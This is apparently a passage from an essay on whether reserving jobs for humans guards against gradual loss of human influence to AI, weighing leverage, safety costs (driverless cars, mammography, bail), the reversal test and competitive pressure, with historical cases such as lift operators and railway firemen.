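The cases suggest that a role gives people leverage when it has four features. First, the institution can't easily get the same result from a machine, a foreign worker or a more compliant colleague. Second, the people in the role can coordinate. If only one person refuses, the task usually moves to someone else. Third, they can refuse without ruining their lives. Fourth, they can see what the institution is doing, since they can't refuse to take part in a plan they don't know about.

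Few roles have all four. The ratings below are rough, and they would vary between countries and employers.

| Role | Hard to bypass? | Can coordinate? | Can refuse safely? | Can see what is being done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast dockworkers | Yes, while ports can't run without them | Yes, through one union | Mostly, within the limits of their contract | Yes |
| Soldiers asked to join a coup | Only if many refuse | With difficulty | No | Often too late |
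| Judges with secure jobs | Yes, if officials obey them | To some extent | Usually | Only what reaches the court |
| Clinicians who review insurance refusals in California | As a group, but not individually | Rarely | Doubtful | Only with time to read the file |
| Migrant workers in the Gulf | As a group, but not individually | Hardly at all | No | Usually |

Most laws that reserve roles for humans address only the first feature, and only partly. California requires a clinician to make each decision to refuse care, but an insurer can still assign the work to whichever clinician objects least. The other features depend on more ordinary protections, such as the right to form a union, secure employment, access to files and a legal defence for people who refuse unlawful orders. Lawmakers could strengthen all of these protections without banning any use of AI.

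The first feature will be the hardest to preserve, because it depends on what machines can do as well as on the law. Dockworkers currently have more leverage than soldiers on almost every count in the table. But once a port can run without people, only their contract will stop the port's owners from doing so, and the current contract expires in 2030.

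## What it costs to keep humans in the role

The staffing rules on the docks mostly cost money, but in other roles such rules may harm people's health or restrict their liberty. If a machine drives more safely than a person, a rule that requires a human driver will lead to some injuries that the machine would have avoided.

Critics can make a strong case against resistance. A rule that reserves a role for humans harms people today to guard against a loss of influence that may never happen. Those people rarely agreed to this, and many are poorer and less organised than the workers whose jobs the rule protects. The harm also grows as AI improves, because the person in the reserved role falls further behind the machine. Premise 6 of the argument for resistance is that no other safeguard does the same with less harm, and nobody can judge that without knowing how large the harm is.

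### How safe driverless cars are

The best measurements come from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58.

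The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has also compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes involving driverless cars to the federal government, whereas most drivers never tell the police about a scrape. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the reports and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places.

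Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars, which often have features such as automatic braking.

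The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is stronger than the evidence for how much safer they are. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busier parts of the city where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. They found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers in San Francisco, 76% fewer in Phoenix and 3% more in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

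Nobody can yet say how many deaths the cars prevent. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Both comparisons leave out motorways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

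Average crash rates can also hide a mistake that every car in a fleet makes. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had been driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. An attentive human might have prevented some of these violations, which is the best safety argument for requiring one in the car.

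### Requiring a person in the car

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council approved an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. The monitor would need a driving licence and earn at least the minimum wage (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Supporters mainly argued that thousands of ride-hailing drivers could otherwise lose their work. Mayor Jacob Frey announced a veto the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026), and the council failed to override it two weeks later (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

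The monitor would have had little to do. Someone who spends 2,000 hours a year in a car averaging 15 miles an hour covers 30,000 miles. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that person would be in an injury crash about once every 50 years. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the monitor would probably miss the rare moment when they were needed, and might then take the blame, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe.

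The rule would also have been expensive. At $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, a monitor for a car that runs 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 a year. A company might decide not to operate, and Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban". Riders would then lose a service that supporters say can't turn away disabled passengers the way some drivers do.

New York City has kept Waymo out. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) blames the mayor, labour unions and the taxi lobby. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January to legalise commercial robotaxi pilots elsewhere in the state, but later withdrew the plan.

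Keeping robotaxis out of a large city might lead to more injury crashes. If a fleet would replace 50 million miles of human driving a year, it would prevent roughly 155 injury crashes a year on Waymo's figures, or roughly 60 on those of Teoh and colleagues. The benefit would be smaller if people would otherwise have made many of the trips by train or not at all.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

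In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND made an early estimate of the lives at stake nationally. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios that varied in how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

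Allowing autonomous vehicles on the road earlier saved more lives over the long run in every combination of conditions the researchers explored, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Even a small improvement in safety prevents many deaths when it applies to a large share of a country's driving, and earlier use also lets the cars improve sooner.

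Kalra and Groves built the model behind these results before any company ran a large driverless service. It counted only deaths, so we can't use it to decide what a society should give up to keep human influence. Its thresholds are also less relevant to the present dispute now that Waymo reports a reduction of more than 75% in injury crashes, though nobody has shown the same for deaths. People who still want a human in the car therefore need a reason other than waiting until the technology is much safer than human drivers.

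### One radiologist or two

In medicine, the best evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which reduced the number of humans without removing them. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI, which scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring scans, and one read the rest.

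Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and cut the number of readings by 44%. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's latest results in *The Lancet*, covering interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers (80.5%, against 73.8%) without causing more false alarms.

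If the same difference held elsewhere, a law requiring two human readers and no AI would leave about 1,400 more cancers undetected for every million women screened. Missing some of these cancers would do no harm, because they would never have made anyone ill. The trial has also not shown that AI reduces deaths.

MASAI doesn't support removing radiologists completely, because at least one read every scan. It does show that the number of humans a rule requires can matter a great deal. A second reader adds little human control if a competent first reader can already disagree with the AI, but takes up time that other patients need. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

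Requiring human care has a different effect on patients who have no doctor. More than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals. When Illinois bans AI therapy, some people there see a human therapist instead, but others get no therapy. In a 2025 trial, people with depression who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, improved considerably more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. Researchers watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised chatbot would be safe. But many patients would otherwise be waiting for care, and lawmakers who have well-served patients in mind can easily overlook them. Other states may decide differently, as Utah has by letting AI issue some prescriptions.

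### Bail and the inconsistent judge

Courts are a harder case, because the most impressive estimate of what AI could do comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 New York defendants whom judges had released before trial or kept in jail, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court.

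No one knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases reach strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers could take the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge. They then compared how many of the remaining defendants missed court under each method.

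The algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed dates. The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, while jailing many who were much safer. If these estimates are right, much of the harm from keeping human judges in this role falls on low-risk defendants who happen to appear before a strict one. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that being jailed before trial makes people more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a job afterwards.

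In real courts, risk scores have achieved much less. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a score, and Megan Stevenson (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that seeing a score did not make judges' decisions significantly more accurate, and that following the score alone would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge.

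Part of the explanation is that the Wisconsin score was a simple points system, while the New York algorithm was more powerful. Judges may also fail to use good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when judges overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, so removing every judge's discretion would prevent many bad overrides but also some good ones.

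India's draft court rules would forbid risk scores even as advice. Evidence from Kentucky and Wisconsin suggests that defendants might lose very little from the ban, while evidence from New York suggests that it could keep thousands of people in jail unnecessarily. A court could run its own experiment to find out which is closer to the truth, but the draft rules would prevent it from using the scores in real cases.

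### Status-quo bias and the reversal test

People who accept these costs may be reasoning well about human control, or they may be showing status-quo bias, which is a preference for the present arrangement just because it is the present one. In a study of Californian electricity customers, one group had much more reliable power than the other. When researchers offered them several combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the one the other group had.

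Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status-quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about whether people should enhance their intelligence. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad should consider whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If she thinks both would be bad, she believes that the present level is at or near the best one, and she should explain why. If she can't, she may have this bias.

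For human roles, the quantity is how much work and how many decisions people keep for themselves. If less human control would be bad, would more be good? A city could bring back lift operators, for example. Hardly anyone wants this, even though lift operators did have some power. In September 1945 a strike by about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York halted much of the city's business for several days.

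If losing earlier roles to machines did no lasting harm, it is unclear why losing the next ones would. Someone in 1950 could have made the case for keeping lift operators that people now make for keeping humans in their current roles. Today's division of work is the result of what machines could do cheaply up to now, and nobody chose it because it was the right amount of human control.

A defender of human roles can reasonably reply that when lift operators lost their jobs, the economy still needed people for nearly everything else, so the operators could find other work and employers still depended on workers. AI may replace people in many roles at once, including the ones they would have moved to. A defender can also pass the reversal test by arguing for more human control than there is now in some places, for example by having compliance officers investigate welfare debts again, as they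 did before Robodebt.

Bostrom and Ord describe a second version, the double reversal test, which is harder for opponents of driverless cars. Imagine that an epidemic leaves a city without half of its drivers, so the city allows driverless cars to fill the gap. A few years later, the drivers recover. Would the city then remove the cars and accept more injuries to have human drivers again? Someone who says no but opposes allowing the cars today has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the transition would harm existing drivers, but that is a better reason to help them through the change than to keep their role forever.

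### Whether the loss would be permanent

The most important reply to the reversal test is that keeping too many humans in institutions is easier to correct than giving up too much control. A society can remove some of those people later, but it may be unable to regain control once people have lost the skill or leverage they would need. It therefore makes sense to err on the side of keeping too many.

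This argument is sound for some roles and weak for others. Driving is easy to take back, at least for now. California suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, within weeks of a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped its driverless service, and people got around the city in other ways. Most adults can drive, and the rest can learn in a few months. Replacing an army with robots would be much harder to reverse, because the people who controlled the robots could use them to stop anyone who tried.

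The change would become harder to reverse if fewer people learned to drive and cities came to depend on the fleets. That is a reason to watch for those signs and keep some capacity in reserve. Either would be much cheaper than keeping a driver in every car today.

Deaths are irreversible too, so lifting a rule that delayed a safer technology does nothing for the people who died because of the delay. Delay is more valuable when people use the time to learn. A five-year restriction on AI in pretrial decisions could be worthwhile if courts tested the technology during those years, but if they only waited, they would face the same choice afterward with little more evidence.

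In a subtler version of the irreversibility argument, each handover might be easy to reverse on its own, but a hundred together would not be, so looking at one role at a time would miss the danger. This implies that a society should keep enough roles, and the right ones, to be able to reverse course, but not necessarily every role. It would naturally start with the roles where it would lose the least by keeping humans.

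### A break-even sum

Someone might accept that all these harms are real and reply that they are tiny compared with the loss of human control. To make this reply precise, suppose restrictions on driverless cars cause 5,000 avoidable deaths a year for ten years. That number is plausible for the United States, where about 39,000 people died on the roads in 2024. If driverless cars did a quarter of all driving and halved the death rate for that share, they would save nearly 5,000 people a year.

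The restrictions then cost 50,000 lives. Let *p* be the amount by which they reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. The expected number of lives they save equals the number they cost when

*p* × 8,000,000,000 = 5,000 × 10

which gives *p* = 1 in 160,000. If the restrictions reduce the risk by more than that, they save more lives on average than they cost. Someone who thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 5% would need to believe only that the restrictions remove about one part in 8,000 of it. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still.

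But almost any restriction passes this test. A rule that caused one death a year for ten years would need to reduce the risk by only 1 in 800 million to pass. Requiring human lift operators or banning spellcheckers in government offices would probably pass too. Nobody could measure such a small effect, so nobody could show that a rule had failed to produce it.

Gradual disempowerment also might not kill anyone. If people survived but lost their influence, and we judged that a tenth as bad as their deaths, the required reduction would rise to 1 in 16,000. A reduction of that size is harder to achieve, but still far too small to check.

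The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the restrictions increase the risk. Frey's office warned that the Minneapolis ordinance was "bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us". Pre-emption would have left the city with less control over driverless cars than before. Expensive rules with few visible benefits could also turn the public against human control in places where it matters more.

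Suppose a rule is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 1 in 10,000. Its expected benefit is zero, so nothing offsets the 50,000 deaths. If the chance that it lowers the risk is 55%, the expected reduction is 1 in 100,000, equivalent to 80,000 lives, which outweighs the deaths. At 52%, it is 1 in 250,000, equivalent to 32,000 lives, which is too few to justify the rule. The result depends on a difference of three percentage points in a probability that nobody can estimate that precisely.

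So anyone who wants to restrict driverless cars to guard against gradual disempowerment should be able to explain how human drivers, in particular, make it less likely. The size of the catastrophe isn't enough to decide whether to restrict them.

The explanation is weak for taxi drivers. A passenger whose driver refuses a trip can usually find another, and drivers don't see what the government or the ride-hailing company is planning. The explanation is stronger for lorry drivers. In September 2000, British hauliers and farmers blockaded fuel depots and left much of the country short of petrol within a week, and the government froze fuel duty two months later. Such a protest would put less pressure on a state that could move all its food and fuel without drivers. The role therefore gives lorry drivers some power, though whether losing it would make people worse off depends on what the drivers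 want.

### Cheaper ways to reserve roles

If only some roles give people power, a society could reserve those for humans and automate the rest. It would apply the tests of leverage, such as whether people in the role can coordinate and refuse safely, and accept serious drawbacks only for roles that passed. Soldiers and judges would probably pass, but taxi drivers and second readers of mammograms probably would not.

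Sometimes the power lies in a different role from the one being automated. A human monitor in a Waymo car could not have changed the software that drove past school buses. People at the company can change it, and people at the federal regulator can order a recall. A government worried about who controls a city's transport could let only humans decide whether to license a fleet, investigate its failures or shut it down. It could also require the city to test every year whether it could cope for a week without the fleet.

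Control of this kind would be much cheaper. Putting a monitor in each of the 2,895 cars in the federal inquiry would cost about $270 million a year on the earlier assumptions. A team of 200 inspectors at $150,000 each would cost $30 million and could find faults that no individual monitor would see. These figures are only illustrative, and inspectors can be lazy or too friendly with the company they inspect. But unlike a monitor, they would have authority over the whole fleet.

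In medicine, the MASAI results suggest keeping one human reader instead of two, perhaps with a rule that she records her own view of some scans before seeing the AI's. For bail, a court could let an algorithm release low-risk defendants automatically but require a judge to approve any detention. California's insurance law similarly restricts refusals of care much more than approvals. Under the bail rule, low-risk defendants would benefit from faster and more consistent decisions. The judge might rubber-stamp the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but she would have more time to consider each one.

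Governments could also make restrictions temporary and tie them to evidence. A city might require monitors until a robotaxi company's cars had driven a set distance with far fewer injuries than human drivers. That would satisfy people whose resistance is performance-based, but not drivers who want to keep their income. Paying those drivers directly would probably cost less than employing monitors.

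However, a country that reserved only powerful roles for humans, such as judges and soldiers, would keep some safeguards against a coup but lose most of its implicit alignment. A ruler could also more easily fill a small number of reserved posts with loyal people. Reserving many more roles would reduce both dangers, but it would also mean more of the injuries, missed cancers and unnecessary detentions that make the case against resistance so strong.

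## Whether resistance lasts under competition

The greater the disadvantage of keeping humans in a role, the harder it is to keep them there when competitors automate it. Premise 5 of the argument for resistance is that firms, professions and countries can bear this disadvantage and still keep humans in their roles.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that most resistance to automation can't last under competition. They argue that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind companies that let AI make the decisions, and may not survive. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, so the human alternative gets worse even before AI takes over. Companies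 that automate can then spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that protect human roles.

### Why both firms automate

Firms may automate even when they would all be better off if none did. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows this with a model in which laid-off workers have less to spend on the products of every firm in their sector. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but shares the lost sales with the other firms.

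In a simple version of the model, a firm that replaces its staff saves *s* but reduces the sector's total sales by *ℓ*, and *N* equal firms share that loss. Each firm gains from automating if *s* > *ℓ*/*N*, but the firms gain as a group only if *s* > *ℓ*.

Suppose two firms each make a profit of $10 million a year with human staff. Replacing the staff of either firm would save that firm $6 million and cost the sector $8 million in sales, half of it from each firm. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, would be:

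| | Firm B keeps people | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps people** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 6, B: 12 |
| **Firm A automates** | A: 12, B: 6 | A: 8, B: 8 |

Firm A makes $2 million more by automating, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and end up with $8 million each instead of $10 million. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms can foresee the outcome, but neither can prevent it alone.

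More competition makes the problem worse. With ten firms, each would bear only $0.8 million of the $8 million loss, so automating would be even more tempting. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep its staff.

The loss in this model is consumer spending, but the problem may be harder when the loss is human influence. If replacing a firm's staff cost the sector only $2 million in sales, each firm would make $14 million when both automated. Neither would want an agreement to keep people, even if the public lost a great deal of influence, so the pressure to keep them would have to come from outside the firms.

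### What changes the payoffs

A government could fine firms that automate. In the example with $8 million of lost sales, any fine above $2 million a year makes keeping people the better choice for both firms. But if inspectors catch only one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $10 million. And if cheaper AI raises the savings from $6 million to $7 million, the gain from automating rises to $3 million, and a certain fine of $2.5 million is no longer enough. The more value a rule makes firms give up, the more they gain by evading it, so a fine fixed by law becomes less effective as AI improves. The $500 penalty in California's new law on automated firing is far too small to solve this problem.

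Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation equal to the losses a firm imposes on its competitors, which is $4 million here. A firm would then automate only if it saved more than the full $8 million. They find that universal basic income would support people's living standards but would not change firms' incentive to automate.

Customers can change the payoffs too. If they would pay each firm $3 million more a year for work done by people, a firm would earn more by keeping its staff whatever its competitor did, and competition would then protect human roles. But customers would need to know who had done the work. The premium could also shrink if AI improves, because surveys suggest that much of the public's resistance depends on AI performing worse than people.

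Firms that deal with each other for many years may also cooperate. Suppose each firm keeps its staff as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the arrangement makes $12 million in the first year and $8 million in every later year, instead of $10 million every year. Breaking it doesn't pay if the firm values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would enforce itself, but the firms in their model choose only once. An agreement could hold in an industry with a few long-lived firms that can watch each other. It would probably collapse if firms could hide their automation, or if one year's head start could ruin a competitor. Competition authorities might also treat it as a cartel.

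Countries are in a similar position, except that no world government can fine them. A treaty can work if each side can tell when the other has broken it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether a human really approves each drone strike, because an army could remove that step with a software update. A treaty may therefore do little to preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders.

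### Whether competition is really so fierce

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are much less worried about such races in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, and that regulation ended these races by making companies pay for the harm they caused. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no straightforward reason for countries to race towards careless use of AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, and countries did not race to build unsafe nuclear power stations even though they raced to build nuclear weapons.

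These examples show that rules can survive competition, but they are all safety rules. Voters can see the injuries these rules prevent, while the benefit of keeping a human in a role may be invisible for decades. If a machine is safer than a person, as seems to be true of driverless cars, safety becomes a reason to remove the person. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, where competition between countries is probably strongest.

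They expect that requiring a human to approve every AI decision would destroy most of the benefit of automation, so the human would either approve decisions without really checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. That would keep many people employed, but this reason for employing them lasts only while AI is unreliable, so it offers little protection if AI becomes good at controlling other AI.

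### Slow diffusion and the evidence from 2026

The essay's main argument is that new technology takes decades to change an economy. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Institutions that predict crime or child abuse still mostly used decades-old statistical methods.

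AI use has grown a lot since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of organisations use AI. According to Pew figures quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), 31% of American adults interact with AI several times a day, which weakens the objection that most people hardly use it. Large companies seem to be changing more slowly. Using its own measure, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the share of adopters had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Adoption was very fast among technology firms and slow but accelerating elsewhere.

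The effect on jobs still looks more like the essay's prediction, though some companies have made large cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. But according to Stanford HAI, companies expect to make larger cuts than they have so far. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan noted that even the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI poses abnormal dangers, accepts that it has affected the labour market slowly. Thompson cited unemployment below 5% and rising employment in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

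Slow early adoption of AI doesn't guarantee that adoption will stay slow. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, but that newer technologies have tended to spread faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the current evidence mixed. It describes the view that highly capable AI could overcome the usual obstacles to adoption itself, by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. In that case, the obstacles would disappear just as the incentive to replace people became strongest.

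Slow adoption of automation is also different from lasting resistance to it. If a hospital hasn't automated its records because its computer systems are incompatible, nobody there is insisting that a human do the work, and the delay ends when someone fixes the systems. Gradual disempowerment could take 40 years and still leave people without influence, although a slower transition would give them longer to organise against it.

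### Whether people will fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects that many would. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the risk worse, such as companies using their profits from AI to lobby for more of it. They leave out feedback that could reduce the risk, such as layoffs leading workers to organise and governments then restricting AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. People might even react strongly enough to change AI's course before it can do what they fear, which he calls a "social singularity".

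He also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in roughly the same way everywhere. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, and the United States has regulated AI more lightly. Adoption does differ greatly between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that over half of people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Early decisions can also last a long time. Britain chose a standard track width in 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies, and rules about human roles might become similarly hard to undo once institutions are organised around them.

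Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker reasons to expect resistance to win. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. He also expects people whose income depends on the AI industry to organise to defend it, perhaps joined by people who have become attached to AI companions. He regards the outcome as open, and notes that a government which suppresses a revolt may end up stronger.

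Fear of a backlash may not stop companies from automating either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a dilemma in which two rival platforms risk social unrest and an emergency ban if both automate fully. Each still does better by automating, whatever the other does, because the unrest hurts both.

When countries automate to different degrees, those that keep human judges and civil servants preserve an example that others could return to. But they may lose to competitors that automate more.

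### Lift operators

Lifts show how quickly resistance can fade. Engineers had built a driverless lift by 1900, but passengers hated it and walked out when they saw there was no operator, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015). Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* says that early push-button lifts mostly served private houses and small apartment buildings. An engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. These dates conflict with 1900 unless the engineer meant lifts for large buildings. If so, missing technology explains much of the fifty-year delay, and passengers' fears explain only part of it.

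The operators' leverage may also have worked against them. Their 1945 strike cost New York $100 million in lost taxes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio, and gave building owners a strong reason to want lifts that didn't need operators.

Once automatic lifts worked well in large buildings, the operators disappeared quickly. In a 1963 news report reproduced by Real Time 1960s, the union president estimated that their number in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. Some passengers were still nervous. Some young women would not board a lift until half a dozen other people were inside, and some new buildings installed cameras. But these fears had practical remedies, and few people seem to have thought it wrong in principle for a machine to operate a lift.

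Such a complete disappearance is unusual. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that, of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only lift operator. A few operators were kept on as an amenity. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes one who still runs a lift from 1926 and whose passengers call the ride "the bright spot of the day". Competition doesn't threaten his job as long as tenants like having him there, but he couldn't bring a city to a halt by stopping work.

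### Firemen without a fire

Firemen on American railways kept their jobs long after losing their original task. On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire that heated the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 the railways agreed to put firemen on them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer.

In 1962 a presidential commission recommended gradually eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines, as Time's *Railroads* reported. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969), the commission found that safety required a fireman only in rare situations. But it wanted yard engines to have a dead-man control, which stops the train if the driver is incapacitated, before they ran without a fireman.

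The firemen's jobs had lasted because the unions could threaten to stop the whole rail network. The National Mediation Board's *PEB 177 Report* describes repeated national crises over real and threatened strikes. Congress removed that threat in 1963 by forcing the two sides into arbitration. The arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", according to Time. The process let the railways cut their payrolls but also protected the people already in the jobs, as SMART's *Lac-Megantic adds voices on crew size issue* recounts. The ruling applied for only two years, and the two sides went back to court over what should follow it. In 1972, 35 years after the first agreement on diesels, they agreed to let most of the remaining jobs disappear as people left them.

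Competition between railways did little to end the arrangement, because the rules covered nearly all of them and no large railway could undercut the others by dropping its firemen. But the rules didn't cover lorries, buses or planes, which were taking the railways' business. The railways claimed that unnecessary jobs of all kinds cost them $500 million a year. A rule can therefore stop companies in one industry from competing to cut jobs and still put the whole industry at a disadvantage.

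The firemen's leverage also came more from the drivers and other staff who might join a strike than from their own work. Trains could have run without the firemen, but not without those other workers. Once Congress intervened, the firemen had little else to bargain with.

### How resistance ends, and what lasts

Resistance can fail, as it did for the lift operators and eventually for the firemen. Failure is easy to see because the workers are gone. A role can also disappear without a dramatic confrontation, when the public stops caring who fills it.

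Evasion leaves the rule in force but moves the work somewhere it doesn't apply. Customers who sent their freight by lorry instead of rail avoided paying for firemen without breaking any rule. A company that sells an AI therapist as a self-help product in Illinois might do something similar. The number of people in the reserved role may not fall for years, so to detect evasion a regulator would have to measure how much of the work they still do.

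Resistance can also survive as an empty post, where a person keeps the title and salary after the task is gone. The firemen held such posts for most of those 35 years, and a reviewer whose oversight is nominal is in much the same position. An empty post can still protect someone's income, and even some leverage if colleagues will strike in support. But it doesn't preserve any human decision-making, and critics can easily attack it.

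Resistance based only on doubts about a machine's performance seems to fade fastest. Once the machine works well and people get used to it, only habit and nervousness are left. In New York, for example, the number of lift operators fell by about 70% in 13 years. Resistance backed by a strong union can last for decades, because a small group with a lot to lose will fight harder than a large public that pays slightly higher prices. But it often ends in a settlement that protects current workers and not the next generation, which is a poor result for anyone hoping to preserve human influence.

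Rules last best when they cost businesses little and cover every competitor. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and the ban was still in force more than 75 years later. Drivers need petrol wherever they are, so New Jersey stations lose few customers to self-service stations in other states. The ban shows that a rule can last, but petrol attendants have almost no power, so it doesn't show that such a rule can protect people from disempowerment.

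There is no good historical test of whether principle-based resistance lasts in powerful roles, because no earlier machine could do the work of a judge or a general. Still, the evidence suggests that resistance to replacing judges is more likely to last than resistance to replacing soldiers. In most criminal cases, a country's courts don't compete with foreign courts. One law can bind all of a country's courts, and many people object to machine judges on principle. Slow courts do have drawbacks, though, and companies can take commercial disputes to private arbitrators, who might use AI. Armies face more direct competition because they have to be able to defeat armies that follow different rules. If AI soldiers were much better at fighting, a country that kept human soldiers would need either a treaty it could verify or allies strong enough to make up the difference.

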